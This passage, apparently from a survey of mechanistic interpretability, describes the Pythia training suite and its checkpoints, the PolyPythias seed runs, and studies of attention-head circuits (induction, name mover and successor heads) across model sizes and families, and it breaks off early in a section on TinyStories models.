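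EleutherAI also published the training data, already tokenised and shuffled, with a script called the batch viewer that returns the sequences used in any range of training steps. Researchers can use it to count how often a word had occurred by any checkpoint. This is more reliable than counting words in the Pile itself, because the models trained on the standard version were not trained on about a tenth of its 334 billion tokens (counted with Pythia's tokeniser). The deduplicated version has only 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it began a second pass at about step 99,000. Biderman and colleagues found no sign that the repetition hurt benchmark scores, and no clear benefit from removing duplicates.

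As of March 2024, Pythia's exact training data was available as tokenised files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so researchers did not have to rebuild it from the Pile's original documents.

### Design choices

The group put consistency across model sizes ahead of performance. Small models usually train on smaller batches than large ones, but every Pythia model used the same batch size, which was four to eight times the usual size for models below 1 billion parameters. All the models also compute attention and the MLP in parallel, which other developers had advised against for models below 6 billion parameters. Despite these choices, the models scored about as well as OPT models of the same size.

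The parallel arrangement affects how circuits are spread across layers. In GPT-2, a layer's MLP reads the residual stream after that layer's attention heads have added their outputs. In Pythia, a layer's heads and MLP read the stream at the same point, so an MLP can use a head's output only if the head is in an earlier layer. A mechanism that fits into one layer of GPT-2 may therefore need two in Pythia.

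Pythia also uses separate matrices to embed tokens and to turn the final residual stream into logits, a choice meant to help interpretability. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both. With a single shared matrix E, the direct path from embedding to unembedding has a table of token pairs, EᵀE, that is symmetric. The path would have to promote "Obama" after "Barack" exactly as much as "Barack" after "Obama", and other parts of the model would have to correct the error. With two matrices, the table can represent word order.

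Separate embedding and unembedding matrices also make the small models look bigger than they are. They hold nearly three-quarters of the 70M model's parameters. Until January 2023 EleutherAI called it the 19M model, and some documents may still use the old names.

### The retrained version

The Pythia models that people now download are a second version. EleutherAI released a preliminary suite while the work was in progress, then retrained all the models and replaced the public copies on March 31, 2023. In the first version, three of the eight sizes were trained with twice the batch size of the rest, and the two largest models followed a different schedule for reducing the learning rate. The first version also lacked the eleven checkpoints before step 1,000.

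Biderman and colleagues reran all their experiments on the retrained models, and the published paper reports only those results. According to EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* download page, retraining made no difference to benchmark scores, but individual heads may still have ended up with different roles. The old models remain available under names ending in "v0", so researchers can still repeat an early experiment on the weights it used.

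The 1B model was trained in a different 16-bit number format from the others, because with the usual format its loss rose suddenly late in training and did not recover.

### Who paid for what

Training one set of eight models took 136,070 GPU-hours on A100s, so the two current sets took about 272,000 GPU-hours, or 31 years on a single GPU. Even the 70M model would have taken three weeks on one GPU. The preliminary version took additional time, and its runs were probably slower because EleutherAI added faster attention code only before the retraining. Stability AI provided the computing.

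A user pays none of this. The finished 70M model is a download of about 140 megabytes and runs on a laptop. Storage becomes the main expense for anyone who wants the whole of training:

storage = parameters × 2 bytes × 154 checkpoints

Storing all 154 checkpoints of the 70M model at two bytes per parameter takes 21.7 gigabytes (70,426,624 × 2 × 154). The 12B model takes 3.65 terabytes, and one full set of eight models takes 7.6 terabytes. Running an experiment on every checkpoint of a model also means running it 154 times. Researchers therefore often use a sample of checkpoints from the larger models.

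Restarting training from the middle is harder because it requires the optimiser's state as well as the weights. This state is a record of recent updates and takes up more space than the model. In March 2024 EleutherAI offered only the last step's optimiser state for download and asked researchers to email for the others.

### Three experiments that needed the order of the data

Biderman and colleagues included case studies to show what the suite made possible. In one, they asked whether a model is more likely to memorise text that it sees late in training. Several of them expected so, because the model would have had less time to absorb the text into its general picture of language. They gave models the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. If order makes no difference, memorised sequences should occur at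 a constant average rate λ, and the chance of finding k of them in a batch should follow the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

The counts for the 12B model closely matched this. A developer therefore can't keep a model from memorising a sensitive document by moving it to the start or end of training. The paper still suggests putting such documents at the start, so that the developer can notice any memorisation before training finishes.

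Another experiment tested whether models do better on arithmetic with numbers that appear more often in their training data. The group asked for products such as 23 times 7 and counted how many times the first number had appeared in the text each checkpoint had been trained on. The table gives the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the most common tenth of numbers and the rarest tenth when the prompt included four worked examples.

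| Training step | 160M | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The small models have small gaps because they rarely get any product right. The paper describes a sudden change after step 65,000 in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, but in these figures the gap was already large at step 39,000 and grew fairly steadily. The effect of model size is much clearer than the timing of the change.

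In the third experiment, the group went back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and trained the model again from there. This meant repeating only 7% of the training. They did this for models of four sizes. On a test of whether models link occupations to the stereotypical pronoun, the bias fell at every size, and in the 6.9B model it reversed. Everything else about the training was identical, so the pronouns must have caused the difference. The bias also fell on a second test of stereotypes, but the scores varied so much during training that the group could not tell whether the fluctuations were real.

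### Different random seeds

Each model in the original Pythia suite was trained only once. A random seed sets a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. A different seed produces a different model, so a mechanism found in one may be an accident of that training run. In 2023 Biderman and colleagues decided against training with several seeds because using 25 would have cost about $10 million.

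Two years later, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new runs at each of the five smallest sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The new runs produced about 7,000 checkpoints and, with the originals, bring the total at these sizes to 50 runs. The additions were feasible because the models are small. At the rates in the table above, nine more runs of each of the 70M, 160M and 410M models would take about 37,000 GPU-hours, roughly half of what a single 12B model took.

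Overall accuracy was very similar from seed to seed, but the answers to individual questions were not. The group compared each run's multiple-choice answers with those of the original run, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For most of training, κ was about 0.5. On a four-option test, where chance agreement is about 25%, that means two models gave the same answer to roughly 62% of the questions. Two models with the same score can therefore disagree on more than a third of the questions. κ was higher, about 0.7, around step 1,000, perhaps because all the models began by choosing the same wrong answers.

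Two of the ten 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, had loss spikes during training and final accuracy more than two standard deviations below average on at least one test. If EleutherAI had used one of these seeds for the original suite, researchers would have spent two years studying a damaged model with nothing to compare it with.

To look for early signs of trouble, van der Wal and colleagues summarised each checkpoint by statistics of its weights, such as their average size and spread, and used an algorithm to sort the checkpoints into five states. Healthy runs passed through the states in order. The two bad runs left one state too soon, well before their accuracy dropped, and later fell back to earlier states. But the method could not reliably predict a run's final accuracy until at least step 120,000 of 143,000, which is too late to save much computing.

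Models with similar accuracy can have different circuits. The group also trained simple classifiers to read grammatical and other information, such as parts of speech, from the models' activations, and these gave consistent results across seeds. These results show that the information is present but not which components put it there. The heads within a layer are interchangeable when training starts, so head 3.2 in one run has no special relation to head 3.2 in another. A general claim about mechanisms therefore has to be that each run develops some head with a given role, which researchers can test using the extra seeds.

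EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* download page lists six further 160M models that let researchers separate the two effects of a seed. Three differ from the original only in the order of the data, and three differ only in their initial weights.

### Heads that connect a word to its meaning

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, used the checkpoints to study how models handle words with several meanings. "Lamb", for example, is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". For 504 pairs of such sentences, they measured the distance between a model's internal representations of the ambiguous word and tested how well it predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. This distance explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for the 14M model, 52% for the 410M model and 60% for the 6.9B model, the best result.

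They then looked for heads that attend from "lamb" to the word before it. They analysed all 154 checkpoints of the 14M model but only 20 of the 410M model. In the 14M model, attention from two heads in layer 3 rose between about steps 1,000 and 2,000, as did the model's score on the task.

Such a head might simply attend to the previous word, whatever it is. Rivière and Trott tested this by changing the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb". One of the two heads switched to "of", while the other still attended to "friendly". The heads that responded were mostly different when a verb settled the meaning of a later noun, as in "swung the bat", or a noun settled the meaning of a later verb, as in "the promise was broken". A few heads in the 410M model attended to the word that settled the meaning in all these arrangements.

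Disabling the heads gave almost the opposite result. The researchers set the query and key matrices of the chosen heads to zero, so that their attention no longer depended on the text, and did the same to other heads in the same layer for comparison. In the 14M model, disabling the chosen heads lowered the explained variation, originally 15%, by about 3 percentage points more than disabling the others did. In the 410M model, the extra loss was about a tenth of a point, and it disappeared by the final layer. The heads in the 410M model were more general, but disabling them had less effect, probably because that model has 16 times as many heads and several do overlapping work. An ablation may therefore have a clear effect in a tiny model and a weak one in a larger model, even if the larger model's heads fit the description better.

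The checkpoints also revealed a shift during training that could not be seen from the finished model alone. In the 14M model, disabling one of the two heads hurt performance most early in training, while disabling the other hurt it most later. Rivière and Trott repeated the analysis of training on the other 14M seeds and found different patterns of specialisation among the heads, so this shift may be specific to the original run.

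### Watching training in a web browser

Looking at a model across many checkpoints used to require custom code. *LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) describes a website that applies the logit lens to Pythia models with 14, 70 and 160 million parameters. A slider moves through training, and a grid shows the top prediction at every layer and position. For the 14M and 70M models, the site has results for 38 checkpoints on a set of prepared prompts. If a user types a new prompt, the browser downloads up to 20 checkpoints and runs them on the user's computer. Once the files have loaded, the 70M model processes a short prompt in less than a tenth of a second per checkpoint on a 2021 laptop processor.

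One prepared prompt is "The capital of Japan is the city of". At step 16, the 70M model's predictions are nearly uniform. By step 64, five very common tokens, such as "the" and the comma, fill two-thirds of the grid across the prepared prompts. "Tokyo" first becomes the top answer at step 8,000, but it is not the top answer for most of the period from step 12,000 to step 56,000. It is the top answer at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints, and its final probability is 8%.

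A researcher who looked at only one checkpoint could conclude either that the model has learned the capital or that it hasn't, depending on the checkpoint. The example comes from one run, so it doesn't show whether this back-and-forth is typical. Researchers could check this with the nine other 70M seeds.

The project also tested storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, which would halve the download. With the simplest method, the compressed model's top prediction in the final layer matched the original's 88% of the time at step 8,000, but only 52% of the time at the end of training. Weights develop more extreme values during training, which makes them harder to compress. Researchers comparing compressed checkpoints could therefore mistake a growing compression error for a change in the model. LensLapse uses 16 bits, which preserved every top prediction in the test.

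### Other families with open checkpoints

Pythia was not the first attempt to publish repeated training runs. Van der Wal and colleagues compare theirs with three others:

| Suite | Models | Runs | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (2021) | GPT-2 architecture, 124M and 355M | 10 | 600 per run |
| MultiBERTs (2022) | BERT, which fills in missing words | 25 | 28 for five of the runs |
| Llama 2 replications (2024) | 7B | 10 | 21 per run, not public |
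| PolyPythias (2025) | Five sizes, 14M to 410M | 50 | 154 per run |

OpenAI did not release GPT-2's intermediate training checkpoints. The Mistral suite, unrelated to the French company of that name, partly fills this gap. Its smaller models have the same dimensions as GPT-2 small, so researchers can watch circuits form in them, though not in GPT-2 small itself.

Newer families, including LLM360 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, have followed Pythia in publishing checkpoints. OLMo's later models trained for much longer, so their checkpoints cover stages that no Pythia model reached, including when Yang and colleagues saw OLMo-2 7B learn to combine word endings. Okada and colleagues also include checkpoints from the multilingual families BLOOM, MAP-Neo and Aquila, whereas Pythia's models know little besides English. Pythia's advantage is that it combines many model sizes, a known data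 order and, for the small models, repeated training runs.

Pythia's small models are weak even for their time. On a set of easy science questions where guessing would score about 25%, the 70M model scores 37% and the 12B model 70%. Models below 1 billion parameters fail at the arithmetic in the case study however many examples they get. On four harder benchmarks, all the PolyPythias models perform no better than chance. Researchers can look for circuits only where a model can do the task, so they can't use these small models to study many of the abilities that make larger models interesting.

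The smallest models also get worse during training. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size they studied except 410M, probably because a residual stream of a few hundred numbers is too narrow to support predictions over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The final checkpoint, which people download by default, may therefore not be the best one to study. If a head stops mattering late in a small model's training, it may be because the model is deteriorating, not because another mechanism has taken over.

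## The same circuits across model sizes and families

An attention head's number identifies it only within its own model, so findings about GPT-2 small and Pythia can apply to other models only if something more general than a list of heads also holds in those models.

### Five ways in which circuits can match

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five "axes of correspondence" for comparing mechanisms in different models. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers classify cells by function, connections and development even though no two brains are identical.

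| Axis | What has to match | Example: induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the components do | They continue repeated sequences in many models |
| Developmental | When they appear in training | They form early, after a few billion tokens |
| Positional | Their layer, or their relative depth | They tend to sit at similar relative depths |
| Relational | How they connect to other components | They depend on previous-token heads |
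| Configurational | Their place or shape in the space of weights or activations | Trott knew of no study |

Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary for calling two circuits the same. The case is stronger if the circuits also develop at the same time or connect in the same way, and where they differ, the models' size or training may explain the difference.

Comparisons between models also need a baseline, because a single model can have several circuits for one task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), repeated searches of the same model from different random starting points found circuits with only about 20% of their connections in common. A modified search found even more distinct circuits that performed about as well, including in Pythia's 160-million-parameter model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that, within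 the same model, a circuit found on one version of the indirect-object task often fails on another, such as one with three people. Low overlap between two models' circuits is therefore weak evidence that the models work differently.

### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on about the simplest mechanism available, the head that attends to the previous token. The test used the nine extra training runs that van der Wal and colleagues made at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. For every head, Trott averaged the attention from each token to the one before it, over the sentences of ten English stories:

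previous-token attention = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σᵢ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence and A(i, i − 1) is the head's attention from token i to the previous one. The models were small enough to run on a laptop.

In all four sizes, the highest-scoring head's attention rose sharply at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. Its rise over training correlated on average at 0.99 between two seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The heads' positions were less consistent. In the 14M model, for example, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others.

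The correlations overstate the agreement somewhat, since any two curves that start low and rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints also came from the first 1,000 steps, so the data cover little of later training. But the agreement between seeds is still informative. Each seed had its own order of training data, so no particular batch of text can have triggered the change in all of them.

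Larger models developed previous-token attention slightly earlier and faster, and reached a higher peak. The higher peak may be partly an effect of the measure, because Trott took the maximum over all of a model's heads, and the 410M model has 384 heads, compared with 24 in the 14M model. Trott measured only where the heads attended and didn't test whether the models' predictions depended on them.

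### Four tasks across the Pythia suite

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, compared whole circuits and used interventions to test them. They chose four tasks that small models can do:

| Task | Example prompt | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "…John gave a drink to" | "Mary" |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" |
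| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number above 32 |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" |

The group estimated each connection's effect using attribution patching averaged over several steps, because patching every connection at every checkpoint would have taken too long. This method later did best overall in the MIB benchmark. The group then chose the smallest set of top-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They did this throughout training for models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For the 6.9B and 12B models, they measured only task performance, because searching for circuits would have required too much computation. Even so, the experiments could have occupied eight data-centre GPUs for up to a month.

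All the models except the smallest ended training with similar scores on each task. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn faster. On the indirect-object task, models from 410M to 2.8B parameters learned fastest, and the 6.9B and 12B models learned about as fast as the 160M model.

The heads behind these abilities appeared at similar points in training. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, which immediately afterward became able to do the greater-than task. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on the indirect-object task. This range is a small part of Pythia's 300 billion training tokens, but it contains only three checkpoints, too few to tell whether one model size was slightly ahead of another.

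Tigges and colleagues suggest that models first learn the skills that are useful most often, which would explain why models trained on the same text learn them at similar times. If so, a model family trained on different text might learn them at different times.

### Heads that change roles

The circuits changed after they formed. In the 160M model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the main successor head, a type that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday", but lost this behaviour late in training, just as head 11.0 acquired it. The model's performance on the tasks did not fall during these changes.

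Tigges and colleagues also checked whether the algorithm had changed. They worked out the 160M model's indirect-object circuit at the end of training and divided it into three steps known from GPT-2 small: detecting the repeated name, shifting the name movers' attention away from it, and producing the answer. Copy suppression heads, which lower the score of a name that has already appeared, take part in the last step.

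For each step, they identified the heads of the expected types at every checkpoint tested and used path patching to calculate:

score = effect of the heads of the expected types / effect of all heads that could act at that step

The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed steady during training, even as individual heads changed roles, and were also high in the larger models. This is good evidence that the main steps persist, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms. At a score of 50%, heads outside the expected types account for half of the effect. The researchers also designed the test around an algorithm they already knew, so it would not identify a second one running in parallel.

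The exceptions included the 70M model, which never learned the task, and the 160M model, whose circuit lacked the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models. Copy suppression heads also had a different effect. In GPT-2 small, where they are called negative name movers, they lower the score of the correct name, but in Pythia they mostly help by lowering the score of the wrong name. Matching heads only by type would miss this difference.

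### Larger models, larger circuits

Circuits generally had more components in larger models. The correlation between model size and the average number of components was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both the indirect-object and agreement tasks, and 0.6 for pronouns. Pythia has only six sizes in this range, so a correlation below about 0.81 is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Only the greater-than correlation is above that threshold, although all four are positive.

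Tigges and colleagues conclude that larger models spread the same role over more heads instead of giving each head a narrower one. But the total number of heads and MLPs also grows, from 54 in the 70M model to 1,056 in the 2.8B model, so a circuit can contain more components while making up a smaller share of the model.

The group also measured how much the circuits changed during training. To compare two checkpoints, it divided the number of components found in both circuits by the number found in either. Larger models' circuits were more stable on this measure, though the pronoun circuit still changed substantially late in training. Some of the measured changes may come from the search method, which keeps only one adequate circuit even when the model has several.

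Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms, and that their results may be specific to Pythia, whose models share an architecture and training setup.

### From GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium

Wang and colleagues looked only briefly at GPT-2 medium, and it remained unclear whether it had the same indirect-object circuit as GPT-2 small. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, studied GPT-2 medium in detail and found all the main types of head from GPT-2 small, though one head worked differently. GPT-2 medium's negative name mover, head 19.1, attends to the repeated name and makes it less likely, which helps the model choose the correct name. The same happens in Pythia, so GPT-2 small may be the unusual case.

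They then asked whether the model uses the same heads for another task, Colored Objects. Each prompt in this task contains one worked example, then a list of objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and a question about the colour of one of them. Both tasks require the model to choose one of several words in the prompt and copy it.

Merullo and colleagues took the 2% most important heads for each task, which gave 32 heads in all, and found that 25 of them (78%) served both tasks. The tasks differed mainly in how the model chose the word. Three S-inhibition heads and the negative name mover mattered only for indirect objects, where they signal which name to avoid. For colours, three "content gatherer" heads fetched information about the object in the question, which indicated the colour to copy. When the researchers stopped these heads from attending to the question,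 accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as guessing among three colours.

GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. The S-inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, so they didn't help. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative name mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

The rise in accuracy is weak evidence by itself because the intervention gave the model information about which answers were wrong. The negative name mover reduces the score of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to wrong answers was bound to raise accuracy. The effect on other heads is more informative. After the researchers changed the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the correct answer, as expected from the indirect-object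 circuit.

Circuits for other pairs of tasks overlapped much less. Only three of the 18 components in GPT-2 medium's greater-than circuit also belonged to the indirect-object circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports figures that show the same for newer models, using circuits drawn from the top 5% of components. In Llama 3.2 3B, the indirect-object circuit shared an average of 13 core components with the circuit for each of five other tasks, while 16 belonged only to it and 15 only to the other circuit. In Gemma 2 2B, an average of 1 was shared, 6 belonged only to the indirect-object circuit and 8 only to the other. The 78% overlap probably reflects how similar Merullo and colleagues' two tasks are.

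The overlap also shrank in larger versions of GPT-2. Of the ten most important heads for each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of the XL model's top heads for indirect objects had the same function on the colour task, though they weren't among the most important there. Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to reach the same answer, so the two tasks share functions more than they share specific heads.

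Circuits can also vary within an architecture because of factors other than size. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that passed a fixed threshold on the indirect-object task. That set contained four heads in GPT-2 small and two or three in models that other researchers trained with GPT-2's architecture and different random seeds.

### Successor heads

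The strongest evidence for a shared component across families, apart from induction heads, concerns successor heads. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, looked for heads that move one step along a familiar sequence, such as numbers, months, days or letters. They tested each head using only the model's weights. Their calculation follows Elhage and colleagues' OV circuit, which gives the effect on the logits of attending to a token, but adds the model's first MLP (MLP₀):

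U (OV) MLP₀(E(token))

A successor head is an attention head that, for more than half of the tokens tested, scores the next item in a sequence above every other item. For "Monday", it must score "Tuesday" above every other day. Researchers found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. GPT-2 Large had none, so neither size nor family guarantees one.

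The heads also seem to use similar representations. Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to find features in the first MLP's output in Pythia-1.4B. The most important features for counting tended to correspond to a number's last digit. One feature was present for "2", "32", "second" and "February". Replacing the feature for 5 with the one for 7 in the representation of "fifth" made the head favour "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such replacements worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They failed for days and letters. The group showed the same last-digit pattern in Pythia-2.8B and a retrained GPT-2 medium, so the evidence for shared representations covers far fewer models than the evidence for the heads themselves.

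The successor head in Pythia-1.4B also helps to complete acronyms, such as the "MT" in an abbreviation for Microsoft Test Manager. Counting accounted for only 38% of the head's total benefit to the model's predictions on ordinary text, although it was the most important head on all 64 prompts that required the next number or letter in a list. The functional match between models therefore covers counting and may not extend to the head's other functions.

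The circuits also develop differently during training. Gould and colleagues saw no sudden change for successor heads like the one for induction heads. In the Pythia circuits that Tigges and colleagues tracked, successor behaviour weakened later in training, while performance on the greater-than task held up.

### Comparing families without matching heads

Models from different families have different numbers of layers and heads, so their heads are hard to compare one by one. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compares activations instead, in a test close to Trott's configurational axis. In each of six models, including GPT-2 small, LLaMA-3.1 and Qwen2.5, the study found a small set of directions in the activations that controls which name the model gives in the indirect-object task. It then compared how activity along these directions varied when two models processed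 the same prompts. The best-matching directions had an average correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.29 when the prompts were shuffled. The models' representations of the task were partly similar even after the study removed what the task itself and the sentence templates would explain.

Some information about individual components also transfers. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes a method that learns to predict which components matter in a larger model from the importance of components in a smaller one. It worked best from the 1-billion-parameter to the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and less well across bigger gaps in size or in Qwen2.5. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that circuits differed between architectures even when the models were of similar size, about 1 billion parameters, and suggests that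 researchers may have to analyse each model family separately.

### Pythia compared with Qwen2.5

If circuits differ between model families, the type of attention may be one reason. Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that attention type affects how concentrated a circuit is more than model size does. In Pythia, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention to save memory, so six or seven of its query heads share each set of keys and values.

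Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance and counted how many removals it took to cause 80% of the possible damage to performance:

| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

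The factual-recall column uses facts that every model in the family knew. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper's text gives eight removals instead of one. Pythia-160M did worse than chance on the induction test, so we can learn little about its circuit from that entry.

Venkatesh counted the components that had to be removed to destroy performance, whereas Tigges and colleagues' circuit sizes count the components needed to preserve 80% of it. The two counts can differ because a circuit with many components can still fail when it loses one.

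Each removal also disables more heads in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia, because removing one set of shared values disables every query head that uses it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, that is six of 336 heads (1.8%), whereas a single head in Pythia-1.4B is 0.26% of the total. If the six removals in the induction test all hit different groups, they disabled 36 heads, more than the 22 in Pythia-1.4B. The apparent difference on that test could therefore come entirely from how removals are counted.

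The location of the damage might explain the gap between 1 and 50 removals for factual recall, which counting can't. In both the 1.5B and 7B Qwen models, the most important heads for factual recall and for indirect objects are in the same group, in the first layer. Two such different tasks are unlikely to share a specialised circuit there. It is more likely that later layers need that group's output to process any text. As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no harm, but this can't rule out general damage from removing part of the first layer. Measuring the models' loss on ordinary text after the removal would be a better check. This objection doesn't apply to the indirect-object result for Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the most important group is in the last layer.

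Venkatesh also reports that Qwen2.5's factual-recall circuits are more stable, because the same heads matter most whether a model is tested on all the facts it knows or only on those the whole family knows. In Pythia-6.9B, the number of removals rises from 4 to 93 between the two sets. But the comparison favours Qwen2.5, because its two sets are much more alike. Its shared set contains 230 of the 330 facts that the 7B model knows, while Pythia's contains only 84 of the 357 that the 6.9B model knows, because Pythia-160M knows so few. The prompts also differed, with questions and answers for Qwen2.5 and unfinished sentences for Pythia.

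Even with a fair count, the design could not separate the effect of attention type from the families' other differences. Venkatesh acknowledges that they differ in training data, tokeniser and training method, but still considers grouped-query attention the simplest explanation. Qwen2.5 (2024) is also newer than Pythia (2023). The amount of training can matter too, as it did when OLMo-2 7B learned to combine word endings. Testing three sizes of each family doesn't help here, because the models within each family share a training history.

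*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) found a similar hint in a model with another type of attention, which compresses keys and values into a shared representation. All five of the model's induction heads were in one layer. The paper suggests that the compression causes this, but we can't tell from one model whether the heads would have been in one layer without it.

To settle the question, Venkatesh proposes training matched models with and without grouped-query attention. Training a pair the size of GPT-2 small would take about a month on a single graphics card, and additional seeds would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

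## TinyStories models

Training for a month per comparison is too slow to answer most questions about why two models differ. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) made training faster by narrowing the text the model learns from, while keeping the standard transformer architecture.

Models with about 125 million parameters, including GPT-2 small, rarely write coherently for long. Eldan and Li, both at Microsoft Research, asked whether English is too hard for such models or whether their training text covers too many subjects. A model trained on Wikipedia has to store many facts as well as learn grammar. If breadth is the problem, a much smaller model should write well about a narrow range of subjects. Eldan and Li chose subjects familiar to a three- or four-year-old.

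Eldan and Li also wanted experiments that needed less computing. In *The Tiny Model Revolution with Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Eldan complained that testing almost any idea about language models took a lot of computing. Li wanted an equivalent of the small image datasets on which researchers could train a good model in a day.

### Generating the stories

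GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories. The main difficulty was making them varied. When Eldan repeatedly asked GPT-4 for a short story without further instructions, about a fifth of the stories were about children scared of the slide at the park.

Eldan and Li collected about 1,500 simple words and sorted them into nouns, verbs and adjectives. For each prompt, they picked a noun, a verb and an adjective at random and asked for a story that used all three. They also listed randomly chosen features for the story, such as dialogue, a plot twist, a moral or a bad ending. One prompt included "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", with dialogue and a bad ending. GPT-3.5 responded with a story about Lily, who decorates her room in an ancient house until a thunderstorm brings the roof down on the decorations.

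If the 1,500 words were split into three groups of 500, there would be 125 million ways to choose one word from each group. The dataset has at most about 2 million stories, so it covers less than 2% of these combinations. The rest can be used to test whether a model can do more than repeat its training text.

A second version, TinyStories-Instruct, puts instructions, such as a summary or a list of words to include, before each story. To test generalisation, Eldan and Li made a copy in which no story came with both a summary and a word list. In the example they give, a model trained on this copy still followed both instructions at once.

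### The models and their grades

The published models have about 1 million to 33 million parameters and one to eight layers. Each took at most 30 hours to train on a single V100, a data-centre graphics card from 2017. The names are only a rough guide to size. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, count 68 million parameters in the four-layer "33M" model. More than half of these are in the embedding table, which covers GPT-2's whole vocabulary, although Eldan and Li used only the 10,000 most common tokens.

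Most standard tests require only a single word or a short phrase as an answer, so they can't measure how well a model tells a story. Eldan and Li had GPT-4 grade the models' writing instead. They wrote about 50 story openings, many of which stopped in the middle of a sentence, and each model completed every opening ten times. They told GPT-4 that a student had written the completion. GPT-4 wrote an assessment, then gave marks out of ten for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening.

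In one story opening, Tom serves Jane some soup, she tastes it and makes a face, and the text stops at "The soup is". A TinyStories model with 28 million parameters continues with "very bitter". In its version, Tom apologises and finds Jane some bread and cheese, which she likes. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, continues with "too old". Tom then angrily tells Jane that her soup has to be "fresh like your daughter", and she cries for more of it.

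This comparison favours the small model because the prompt resembles its training stories, while GPT-2 XL learned from web pages. The grades may also favour the small model, since GPT-4 wrote many of those stories and could be giving higher grades to text that resembles its own.

Eldan and Li also checked whether the models were copying the training stories. They found that most of the four- and five-word sequences in the completions never occur in those stories, but they could not rule out that the models reuse whole plots with new details.

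### Width and depth

Eldan and Li report that a model's knowledge of facts depends more on its width, while its ability to keep track of a story depends more on its number of layers. A one-layer model with 21 million parameters got some of the nine factual prompts right but none of the six that tested context. In one of these six, Alice has an apple and a carrot in her bag, gives the apple to Jack and reaches into the bag again. The one-layer model has her take out the apple, while the eight-layer model with 28 million parameters correctly has her take out the carrot.

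Eldan offered an explanation to The Cognitive Revolution but stressed that it was a conjecture. Information can move between positions once in each attention layer. Suppose Lily wants a cat or a dog and her mother says no to the dog. The model must first connect the refusal to "dog", then combine that with the two original options to get "cat". A fact such as the capital of France needs only one lookup, and a wider model has room for more such facts.

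Adding layers also adds parameters, so part of the benefit could come from size. Some models with published grades have different shapes but the same number of parameters in their layers (12 × layers × width²), which allows a fairer comparison. Each cell below gives the shallower model's grade first. The last column comes from models trained on TinyStories-Instruct.

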